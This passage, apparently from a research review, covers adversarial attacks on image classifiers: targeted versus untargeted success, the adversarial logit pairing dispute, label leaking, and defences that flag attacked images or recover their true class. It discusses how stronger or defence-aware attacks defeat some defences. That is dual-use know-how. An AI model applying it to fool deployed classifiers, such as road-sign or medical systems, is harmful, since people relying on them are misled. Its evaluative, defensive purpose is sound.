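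Weak attacks also widen the difference between finding any wrong class and reaching a random one. When Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM on undefended networks and let it use steps of any size, it found a wrong class for every ImageNet photograph but reached a random target for only 2%. The figures were 100% and 42% on MNIST, and 99% and 51% on CIFAR-10. The iterative version reached 99% of its random targets on ImageNet, so FGSM failed there because it was a weak attack. A researcher who tested these networks with FGSM and random targets would have thought them more robust than they were.

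A targeted attack can fail and still leave the classifier wrong, if the image ends up in a third class. This lowers accuracy under attack but does not raise the attacker's success rate, so "98% of targeted attacks failed" is a weaker claim than "98% of attacked images kept their correct label".

### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

These issues came together in 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that penalises a network when its logits for a clean image differ from those for the attacked version:

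$$J + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert Z(x_i) - Z(x_i^*) \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss on $m$ training images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to label both versions as cats. The penalty also trains it to treat the attacked picture as similar to this particular cat. Kannan and colleagues hoped this would lead the network to rely on meaningful features.

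They reported a large improvement on ImageNet. Against an attacker with full access to the network and changes of up to 16/255, the most accurate earlier defence they tested kept 1.5% accuracy and their own version of PGD training kept 3.9%. Logit pairing kept 27.9% on Inception v3 and 30.2% on a ResNet-101.

Kannan and colleagues tested their ImageNet models only with attacks that targeted a random class or the least likely one, and none took more than ten steps. They also used targeted attacks in training. They were following advice from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who considered untargeted success on ImageNet nearly meaningless because the attack may only make the model confuse two similar breeds of dog.

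Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the limit of 16/255 and used random targets, but let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps. The attack reached its target for 98.6% of images and left 0.6% correctly labelled. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correctly labelled.

The original authors accepted the result for the released network, but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% is for Inception v3, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, so the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% compares two different networks.

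The number of steps seems to have mattered much more than the type of target. Engstrom and colleagues first ran the original evaluation code with 100 steps instead of 20, and accuracy fell considerably. Their plots showed a bumpier loss surface around some images, where gradient steps made slow progress. With enough steps, aiming for a random label lowered accuracy nearly as much as allowing any wrong label. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) later made the same diagnosis.

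So the episode is weak evidence that random targets by themselves inflated the results. Engstrom and colleagues objected to them on principle, because reaching a chosen class is harder for an attack, so a defence achieves less by resisting it. They also noted that training on targeted examples departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker makes the worst permitted change, whatever class it leads to.

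The dog-breed argument is still a good argument about harm, because someone may reasonably care more about a dog classified as an airplane than about a husky classified as a malamute. But a defence that claims to keep labels correct has to prevent both errors.

### What a test of a defence now has to include

Current tests of defences count any wrong label as a failure. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark package, runs targeted attacks against several likely wrong classes and combines them with untargeted attacks. It counts an image as protected only if all of them fail, so the result doesn't depend on a single random target.

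For transferred attacks, Wang and colleagues recommend untargeted success at the small limit of 4/255 as the main measure, using only images that every network under comparison labels correctly before the attack. The small limit reduces accidental errors, and restricting the images keeps mistakes the networks make without an attack from counting as successes for it.

A random target is still reasonable when the threat is an attacker who wants a particular label, or when the researcher wants to measure the damage a serious confusion would do. The researcher should then report how the targets were drawn, how many steps the attack took and whether more steps would have changed the result. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the attack did poorly because the target was distant or because the search stopped too early.

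### Label leaking

Label leaking, in which a network infers the true label from the attack's changes to the pixels, can also make a test misleading. Kurakin and colleagues measured it on Inception v3 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, with one-step adversarial examples making up half of each batch. The table gives accuracy when they used the same attack for training and testing. The limits on pixel changes are in levels from 0 to 255.

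| Attack | Clean images | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, computed from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM attack raised accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after an attack that doesn't.

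In a linear classifier with two classes, A and B, an adversarial perturbation can reveal the true label. The loss for an A always rises in the direction $w_B - w_A$, and the loss for a B in the opposite direction. FGSM therefore adds one fixed pattern to every A and its negative to every B. A network trained on these images can learn to classify an image as A by detecting the first pattern, regardless of what the photograph shows. In a deep network the pattern varies with the image, but the pattern from a single gradient step may still be regular enough for the network to recognise.

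The leak can also go unnoticed. An MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper leaked no more than 79 of 10,000 labels. The attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell at most attack strengths and did not reveal the leak.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. The tester can instead use the network's own prediction or target another class. For training, they found the best balance with random or least likely targets. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained with random targets had 76.4% accuracy on clean images and between 72.5% and 76.5% on FGSM images. Training with the predicted class gave only 40% to 43% accuracy on FGSM images, little better than no adversarial training.

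Their explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in images made without true labels, and attributes it to one-step adversarial training itself. After such training, a small step along the gradient could lower the loss instead of raising it, so the attack pushed images towards the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), show that a network can minimise its one-step training loss by making a linear estimate of the loss unreliable. The single step then points in the wrong direction, so the effect can arise without the network inferring the true class from the perturbation.

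Under either explanation, high accuracy against a one-step attack does not show that a network can resist an attack with many steps. Even Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network without label leaking had only 1.5% accuracy at a limit of 16 when the attack took many steps towards the least likely class, compared with 0.7% for the network without adversarial training.

Label leaking helps the network give the right label, whereas pattern vulnerability lets a defender infer the true class from a wrong label. Keeping the true label out of the attack formula does not prevent pattern vulnerability. DeepFool needs only the network's prediction on the clean input, yet Li and colleagues found it the easiest attack to reverse.

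A random target removes nearly all the information from the output class of a successful attack, but some may remain in the pixels. The direction that lowers the loss for target $t$ is

$$-\nabla_x J(x,t) = \nabla Z_t(x) - \sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla Z_k(x).$$

If the network assigns a probability of 0.93 to class 7 for a clean image of a 7, and the random target is 2, the first step raises the logit for 2 and lowers the logit for 7 with a weight of 0.93. The change to the image therefore depends on its original class, even though the target is random.

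## Defences that use scores and features to name the source class

When an attack chooses its target at random, the wrong label gives almost no information about the true class, but a defender who runs the classifier also has its scores and the features its layers compute. In the PRAC experiments, the true class was among the attacked ResNet-50's five highest-scoring classes more often than it was among five guesses based on the wrong label, for every attack except L-FGSM. Some defences use this extra evidence only to flag attacked images, while others also identify the class the images came from.

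### When the source class is worth knowing

*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) describes two ways an attacked image can reach a classifier. In the first, an honest sender submits an image and an attacker intercepts and alters it. The sender still wants to know what the image shows, so a correct label is useful. In the second, the attacker takes an image from a private collection, alters it and submits it. Miller and colleagues argue that a correct label then benefits only the attacker, because nobody else cares what the image showed. The same is true if the attacker intercepts the classifier's answer before it reaches the sender.

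Detecting the attack is useful in both cases because the defender can then block the attacker, ask a person to decide, or act more cautiously. For example, a hospital that detects a tampered X-ray should take a new scan before making a diagnosis.

The argument assumes that an image supplied by the attacker matters to nobody else, which isn't always true. Whether the true class is worth recovering depends more on who will use it than on who supplied the image. The operators of an online service that receives an altered photograph of a hospital room want to know its true class, even though the user who supplied it also altered it. In the military setting that Kwon and colleagues describe, one side alters what the other side sees, and the other side wants to know what is really there.

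An attacker who intercepts an image usually doesn't know its true class either, so changing the classifier's label may correct a mistake. Miller and colleagues make an exception for a person who alters a physical object such as a road sign, since that person can see what it is.

Detecting an attack without correcting the label is also a problem for road signs. Miller and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down, pull over and wait for instructions when it detects an attack. Morimoto and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous, because the altered sign may have been a speed limit. If the car discards the image, it may drive past a stop sign. A hospital can repeat a scan, but a car has only a few seconds and no way to replace the sign, so identifying the source class is more useful for the car.

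The defender must also consider how often the named class will be right. Miller and colleagues recommend allowing a classifier to reject an image when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a rejection, and a right answer does no harm, the defender should name a class only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

### How ADA detects an attack

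Miller and colleagues developed a detector called ADA (Anomaly Detection of Attacks). They reason that an image of a 7 altered so that the network labels it 9 must still look like a 7 to a person, so its features inside the network should be unusual for a 9 and suspiciously typical of a 7.

The defender first chooses a layer of the network. For each class $c$, the defender fits a probability density $f(z|c)$ to the features $z$ that clean training images of that class produce there. This takes no attacked images. ADA then handles a new image in five steps:

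1. Record the output class $j$.
2. Compute the image's features $z$ in the chosen layer.
3. Find the class $s$, other than $j$, with the highest density $f(z|s)$. This is the estimated source class.
4. Scale the densities of $j$ and $s$ so that they add up to 1, giving $P_j$ and $P_s$. Do the same with the network's softmax probabilities for the two classes, giving $Q_j$ and $Q_s$.
5. Measure the disagreement between the two pairs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold:

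$$D(P \Vert Q) = P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j} + P_s \ln\frac{P_s}{Q_s}.$$

In a made-up example, the network labels an altered 7 as a 9, with scaled probabilities of 0.9 for 9 and 0.1 for 7. The features are four times as typical of 7s as of 9s, so the densities give 0.2 for 9 and 0.8 for 7. The divergence is about 1.36. For a real 9 with the same softmax probabilities, but with densities that give 0.95 for 9 and 0.05 for 7, the divergence is only about 0.02.

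Because of the scaling, only the ratio of the two densities matters, so an image whose features are unusual for both classes can go undetected if that ratio agrees with the softmax probabilities. ADA therefore tests whether an image resembles the wrong class, and may miss images that resemble no class.

Miller and colleagues made several improvements to this basic version. They compute the divergence at more than one layer and keep the largest value, since an attack may leave its clearest traces early or late in the network. They also stop relying on a single estimate of the source class. Each class $c$ other than $j$ receives a probability

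$$P(S = c) = \frac{f(z|c)}{\sum_{k \neq j} f(z|k)},$$

and the detector averages the divergences over all these classes, with a weight for each pair:

$$\sum_{c \neq j} P(S = c)\, \frac{D(P^{(c)} \Vert Q^{(c)})}{P(\text{label } j \mid \text{true class } c)}.$$

The denominator is the normal confusion rate, which is how often the network labels clean images of class $c$ as $j$. The defender can measure it on a validation set, replacing any zeros with small values.

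The last improvement is to model the features in pairs instead of all together, because an attack may disturb only a few of them. A layer with 400 features has 79,800 pairs. Pairs are weighted more heavily if the network gives their features large weights in the next layer.

### Results on digits and photographs

Miller and colleagues tested ADA on MNIST with LeNet-5, which labelled 98.1% of clean test images correctly, and on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network that labelled 89.47% correctly. They attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly, so the source class and the clean prediction are the same. The attacks were FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's method, and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

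The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show one possible threshold.

| Dataset | Attack | Version of ADA | AUC | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
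| MNIST | FGSM | basic, one layer | 0.992 | 94% | 3% |
| MNIST | JSMA | feature pairs | 0.989 | 91% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | several layers, weighted | 0.924 | 80% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | feature pairs | 0.911 | 81% | 12% |

The JSMA result is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that only counted white regions reached an AUC of 0.97. JSMA adds isolated white specks to digits that are usually a single connected white shape. Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 was a harder test. At a false alarm rate of 28%, ADA caught 96% of the attacked images, compared with 81% for the best earlier method in Miller and colleagues' comparison.

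False alarms would still be a serious problem if the defender replaced the label of every flagged image. Suppose 5% of incoming photographs are attacked and ADA runs at the setting in the last row of the table. Only about 26% of the flagged images would have been attacked, and a new label for the rest would usually be wrong. ADA was also more likely to flag misclassified clean images than clean images overall. In one test with FGSM, it flagged 15.92% of the misclassified clean images and 8.45% of all clean images, perhaps because a clean image with the wrong label can look much like an attacked one.

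Miller and colleagues don't report how often the estimated source class was right. The detection rates don't measure this, because a wrong estimate can also produce a large divergence. Their system never replaces the label of a flagged image with the estimated source class, which fits their view that correction is often useless.

They also tried a defence-aware attack on CIFAR-10, with a detection threshold that flagged 14% of clean images. At best, about 25% of attempts both changed the label and escaped detection. The attack was a simple search that changed one colour value at a time and kept any change that helped, so a stronger search might succeed more often.

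In a follow-up also titled *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) used ADA to catch attackers earlier, while they were querying a classifier to build a copy of it. Those queries come in batches, so the detector can combine weak evidence from many images. This approach does not try to identify the source class.

### A random target may look more suspicious

ADA divides each divergence by the rate at which the network confuses the two classes on clean inputs, so the weight given to a random target depends on which class is drawn. If a network labels 2% of clean 7s as 9s and 0.1% as 6s, ADA multiplies the divergence by 50 for a 7 labelled 9 and by 1,000 for a 7 labelled 6. The weight is larger for the 6 because that label is harder to explain as an ordinary mistake.

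An untargeted attack tends to change the label to a class similar to the source class, and the network probably also confuses the two without an attack. A random-target attack produces every pair of source class and wrong label equally often, including rare ones such as a 7 labelled 6. A random target should therefore hide the source class from a defender who sees only the label, but make the attack look more suspicious to a defender who uses ADA's weights.

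This is an inference, and the ADA experiments can't confirm it. Miller and colleagues chose every target uniformly at random from the wrong classes, so they had no ordinary untargeted attack for comparison. The classes that a network confuses on clean images may also differ from those that an attack reaches most easily. A random target usually requires more distortion, which could make an attack easier to detect whatever weights the detector uses.

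It is also unclear how much the weights help. Miller and colleagues added them together with the average over possible source classes and didn't separate the two effects. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the two additions raised the AUC from 0.876 to 0.924. On MNIST images with added noise, the AUC was almost unchanged, at 0.955 compared with 0.957.

An attacker who wants to avoid detection and also hide the source class faces a trade-off when choosing a target class. The wrong label reveals more about the source class if the model often confuses the two, but choosing a target that the model rarely confuses with the source may make the attack easier to detect. A researcher could measure this trade-off by running the same attack with and without random targets against the same detector, and reporting both the detection rate and the retrieval accuracy.

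A random target does not weaken ADA's estimate of the source class in the same way, because that estimate doesn't use the class map. A defender who knew the map could add it. Using the symbols from the theory section, and assuming that the features of attacked images follow the same densities as those of clean ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i \mid j, z) \propto \pi_i\, C_{ij}\, f(z|i).$$

If the classes are equally common and the targets uniformly random, $\pi_i$ and $C_{ij}$ each have the same value for every possible source class, so the formula reduces to ADA's estimate. Choosing targets at random removes the evidence in the class map but not the evidence in the features. The assumption about the densities holds only approximately, since the attack must change some features to change the label.

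### Adding noise to find the source class

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) look for the source class by adding random noise to the suspicious image. An attacker chooses every pixel change carefully, so noise tends to undo part of the effect, which raises the true class's score relative to the wrong class's score.

Adding noise and reading the new label rarely recovers the true class. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class but did not become the highest. They therefore measure how the scores change instead of waiting for the label to change.

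Let $y$ be the output class and $z$ a candidate source class, and let $f_y$ and $f_z$ be their logits. For noise $\eta$, the change in the gap between the two is

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

Noise also changes the scores of clean images, and it changes some pairs of classes more than others. Roth and colleagues use clean training images of class $y$ to find the normal mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ for each pair. They then average the standardised change over many draws of noise:

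$$\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right].$$

They flag the image if the change for any candidate reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for that pair:

$$\max_{z \neq y}\big\{\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\big\} \ge 0.$$

To correct the label, they return the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_z \big\{\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\big\}.$$

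Setting $\bar{g}_{y,y}$ and $\tau_{y,y}$ to zero means that the image keeps its label if no other class passes its threshold.

In a hypothetical example, an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a car as "truck". Adding noise to the photograph raises the score of "ship" by 3.5 and the score of "car" by 3, both relative to "truck".

| Candidate | Change for this image | Normal change for trucks | Standard deviation | Standardised change | Minus a threshold of 2 |
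|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Car | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The method flags the image and returns "car". Without the standardisation, it would have returned "ship", because adding noise to any picture of a truck raises the "ship" score a lot.

Roth and colleagues tested the method with PGD on a wide residual network (WResNet) and two smaller convolutional networks, all for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images with the correct label.

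| Network | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, corrected | Defence-aware attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WResNet | 96.2% | 2.6% | 92.7% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% | 3.9% | 89.5% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 73.5% | 14.5% | 67.6% | 56.5% |

On WResNet, correcting labels also left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, at 96.0%. The detector flagged 99.1% of attacked images and only 0.2% of clean ones. If 5% of incoming images were attacked, about 96% of the flagged images would be attacked ones, compared with 26% for ADA at the setting used earlier. The two figures come from different attacks and networks, but they show how much a low false alarm rate matters to a defender who wants to change labels.

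Roth and colleagues obtained the corrected accuracies by supplementing the formula for $G(x)$ with a small logistic classifier for each output class. Each classifier takes the standardised changes for all the other classes and predicts the source class. They found that this improved accuracy, especially when several classes were well above their thresholds.

Unlike the basic test, these classifiers must be trained on attacked images. Each is trained only on examples with a single output class, so it could learn which source classes most often lead to that label. Some of the 92.7% may therefore come from the same pattern that PRAC uses. Choosing targets at random would remove this pattern, but Roth and colleagues report no separate results for random targets.

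The classifiers worked on attacks they had not seen in training. On the 7-layer network, corrected accuracy was 92.9% for a version of PGD that limits the $L_2$ distance and 77.9% for Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ method. On ImageNet, Roth and colleagues tested only detection, and they detected more than 99% of attacked images on all five networks. It is unknown how well the method can pick the source class from 1,000 candidates.

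Roth and colleagues found that their attacked images were slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, with mean $L_2$ distances of 0.37 and 0.27 respectively. Closeness to a boundary therefore can't explain why their noise test detects attacked images. The finding also matters for Morimoto and colleagues' method, which attacks a suspicious image again on the assumption that it lies just past a boundary. That assumption fits minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool better.

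Roth and colleagues designed an attack that took the noise into account (last column of the accuracy table). Against it, detection on WResNet fell to 71.4%, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean images. Corrected accuracy fell to 56.0%, close to the 55.2% that an adversarially trained WResNet kept against ordinary PGD. In the earlier example, naming a class is worthwhile only above 80%, so a defender in that position should trust the corrected label against the ordinary attack but not against the defence-aware one.

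Later evaluations using attacks designed with the defence in mind defeated the method, so even the 56.0% figure was too optimistic. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) cites those evaluations and examines the noise test and eight other defences against attackers who cannot see the network's parameters. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence.

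### Thresholds for each output class

In *Lie to Me*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2022) detect adversarial attacks on remote-sensing images by setting a separate confidence threshold for each output class. They build on the finding that classifiers assign attacked aerial images to particular wrong classes.

For example, to find the threshold for "forest", the defender collects the classifier's confidence on real forests that it labels correctly and on attacked images that it labels "forest". Logistic regression then finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups. If the classifier labels a new image "forest" with confidence below that level, the defender treats the image as attacked.

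On average over several settings, the defence cut the fooling rate by 97.76% for FGSM, 99.77% for its iterative version, 97.95% for Carlini and Wagner's method and 68.18% for DeepFool. The fooling rate falls whenever the defender rejects an attacked image, so these figures measure detection. The defence doesn't name the source class, although a defender could pass the rejected images to a lookup such as PRAC.

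The rule works only if attacked images have lower confidence than clean ones. Many attacks can continue until the wrong class has a high probability, as private FGSM does when it aims for 0.99, and such images could pass the threshold. Random targets might also cause problems if the defender sets thresholds using examples from an ordinary untargeted attack. Some output classes will have few such examples, but a random-target attack would use those classes as often as any others. The four attacks in the study don't test this unless their targets were random, and the abstract mentions neither random targets nor a defence-aware attack.

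### Subtracting the alteration

A defender who could work out exactly what the attacker added could subtract it and classify the original image. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained a U-Net, a network whose output has the same size as its input image, to estimate the alteration $G(x^*)$. The recovered image is

$$x' = x^* - G(x^*).$$

The method is trained to estimate the true alteration and to recover an image that the classifier labels the same way as the clean image, even if that label is wrong. For a clean image, the estimated alteration should be close to zero.

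Dong and colleagues trained and tested the U-Net on adversarial images made with PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner method. The table shows the accuracy of six classifiers before the attack, after the attack and after the subtraction.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 67.27% | 19.35% | 67.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 65.78% | 18.17% | 57.27% |
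| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 79.47% | 19.42% | 63.68% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 66.73% | 5.69% | 53.78% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 62.47% | 5.80% | 52.62% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 60.13% | 24.47% | 51.29% |

On CIFAR-10, the subtraction restored all the accuracy that MobileNetV2 had lost to the attack. In the other five cases, it restored between 74% and 83% of the lost accuracy. The figure of 24.47% for VGG19 looks odd because the paper's separate results for the three attacks on that network are all below 14%. The CIFAR-10 networks are also weak compared with those in the other studies here, so the results may not hold for better networks.

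The method may depend heavily on knowing the attack. Dong and colleagues built a detector that examines the estimated alteration. When they trained the whole system only on Carlini and Wagner's attack, it did no better than chance at recognising PGD or DeepFool images, but a system trained only on PGD did recognise Carlini and Wagner's images. Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the recovery experiment with attacks missing from the training data.

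Differences between attacks can also help the defender. Dong and colleagues trained another version of the detector to identify which of the three attacks had produced an image, and it worked on images made for other networks too. PRAC needs this information to choose which record of wrong labels to use, but nobody seems to have combined the two methods.

Random targets should not affect the subtraction directly, because the U-Net estimates the alteration without using the wrong label. But a targeted attack may alter images differently from the untargeted attacks in the training data. Dong and colleagues report no comparison with random targets. Their robustness test added random black and white specks to clean images, so it did not cover an attacker who knows about the U-Net and tries to mislead it.

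### Defences published in 2026

Of the recent defences, the one by Morimoto and colleagues tries most directly to recover the source class. It runs a second attack on any image that a separate detector has flagged, and it also works on speech. They contrast it with earlier methods that add a correcting change to every input, which can lower accuracy on clean images. Their defence changes only flagged images, so its accuracy on clean images depends on how often the detector flags them by mistake.

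The tests covered attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients and targeted attacks on highly ranked classes, but not attacks with uniformly random targets. The experiments Morimoto and colleagues report also don't include an attacker who knows that the defender will attack the image again.

*Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification* (2026) describes another defence, which tries to make the classifier give the right label immediately. A network module separates features that attacks disturb easily from more stable ones, extracts what is still useful from the disturbed features, and combines it with the stable ones. The module uses "soft thresholding" to suppress weak correlations between features, which is unrelated to the confidence thresholds in *Lie to Me*.

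The researchers tested it on UC Merced and two other collections of aerial images, and report that it performed better than other defences against both known and unknown attacks. If the module works, there is no wrong label from which to infer the true class. The abstract doesn't mention random targets or defence-aware attacks. The unknown attacks may not have been designed to defeat the module, so the results don't show how well it would do against an attacker who knows how it works.
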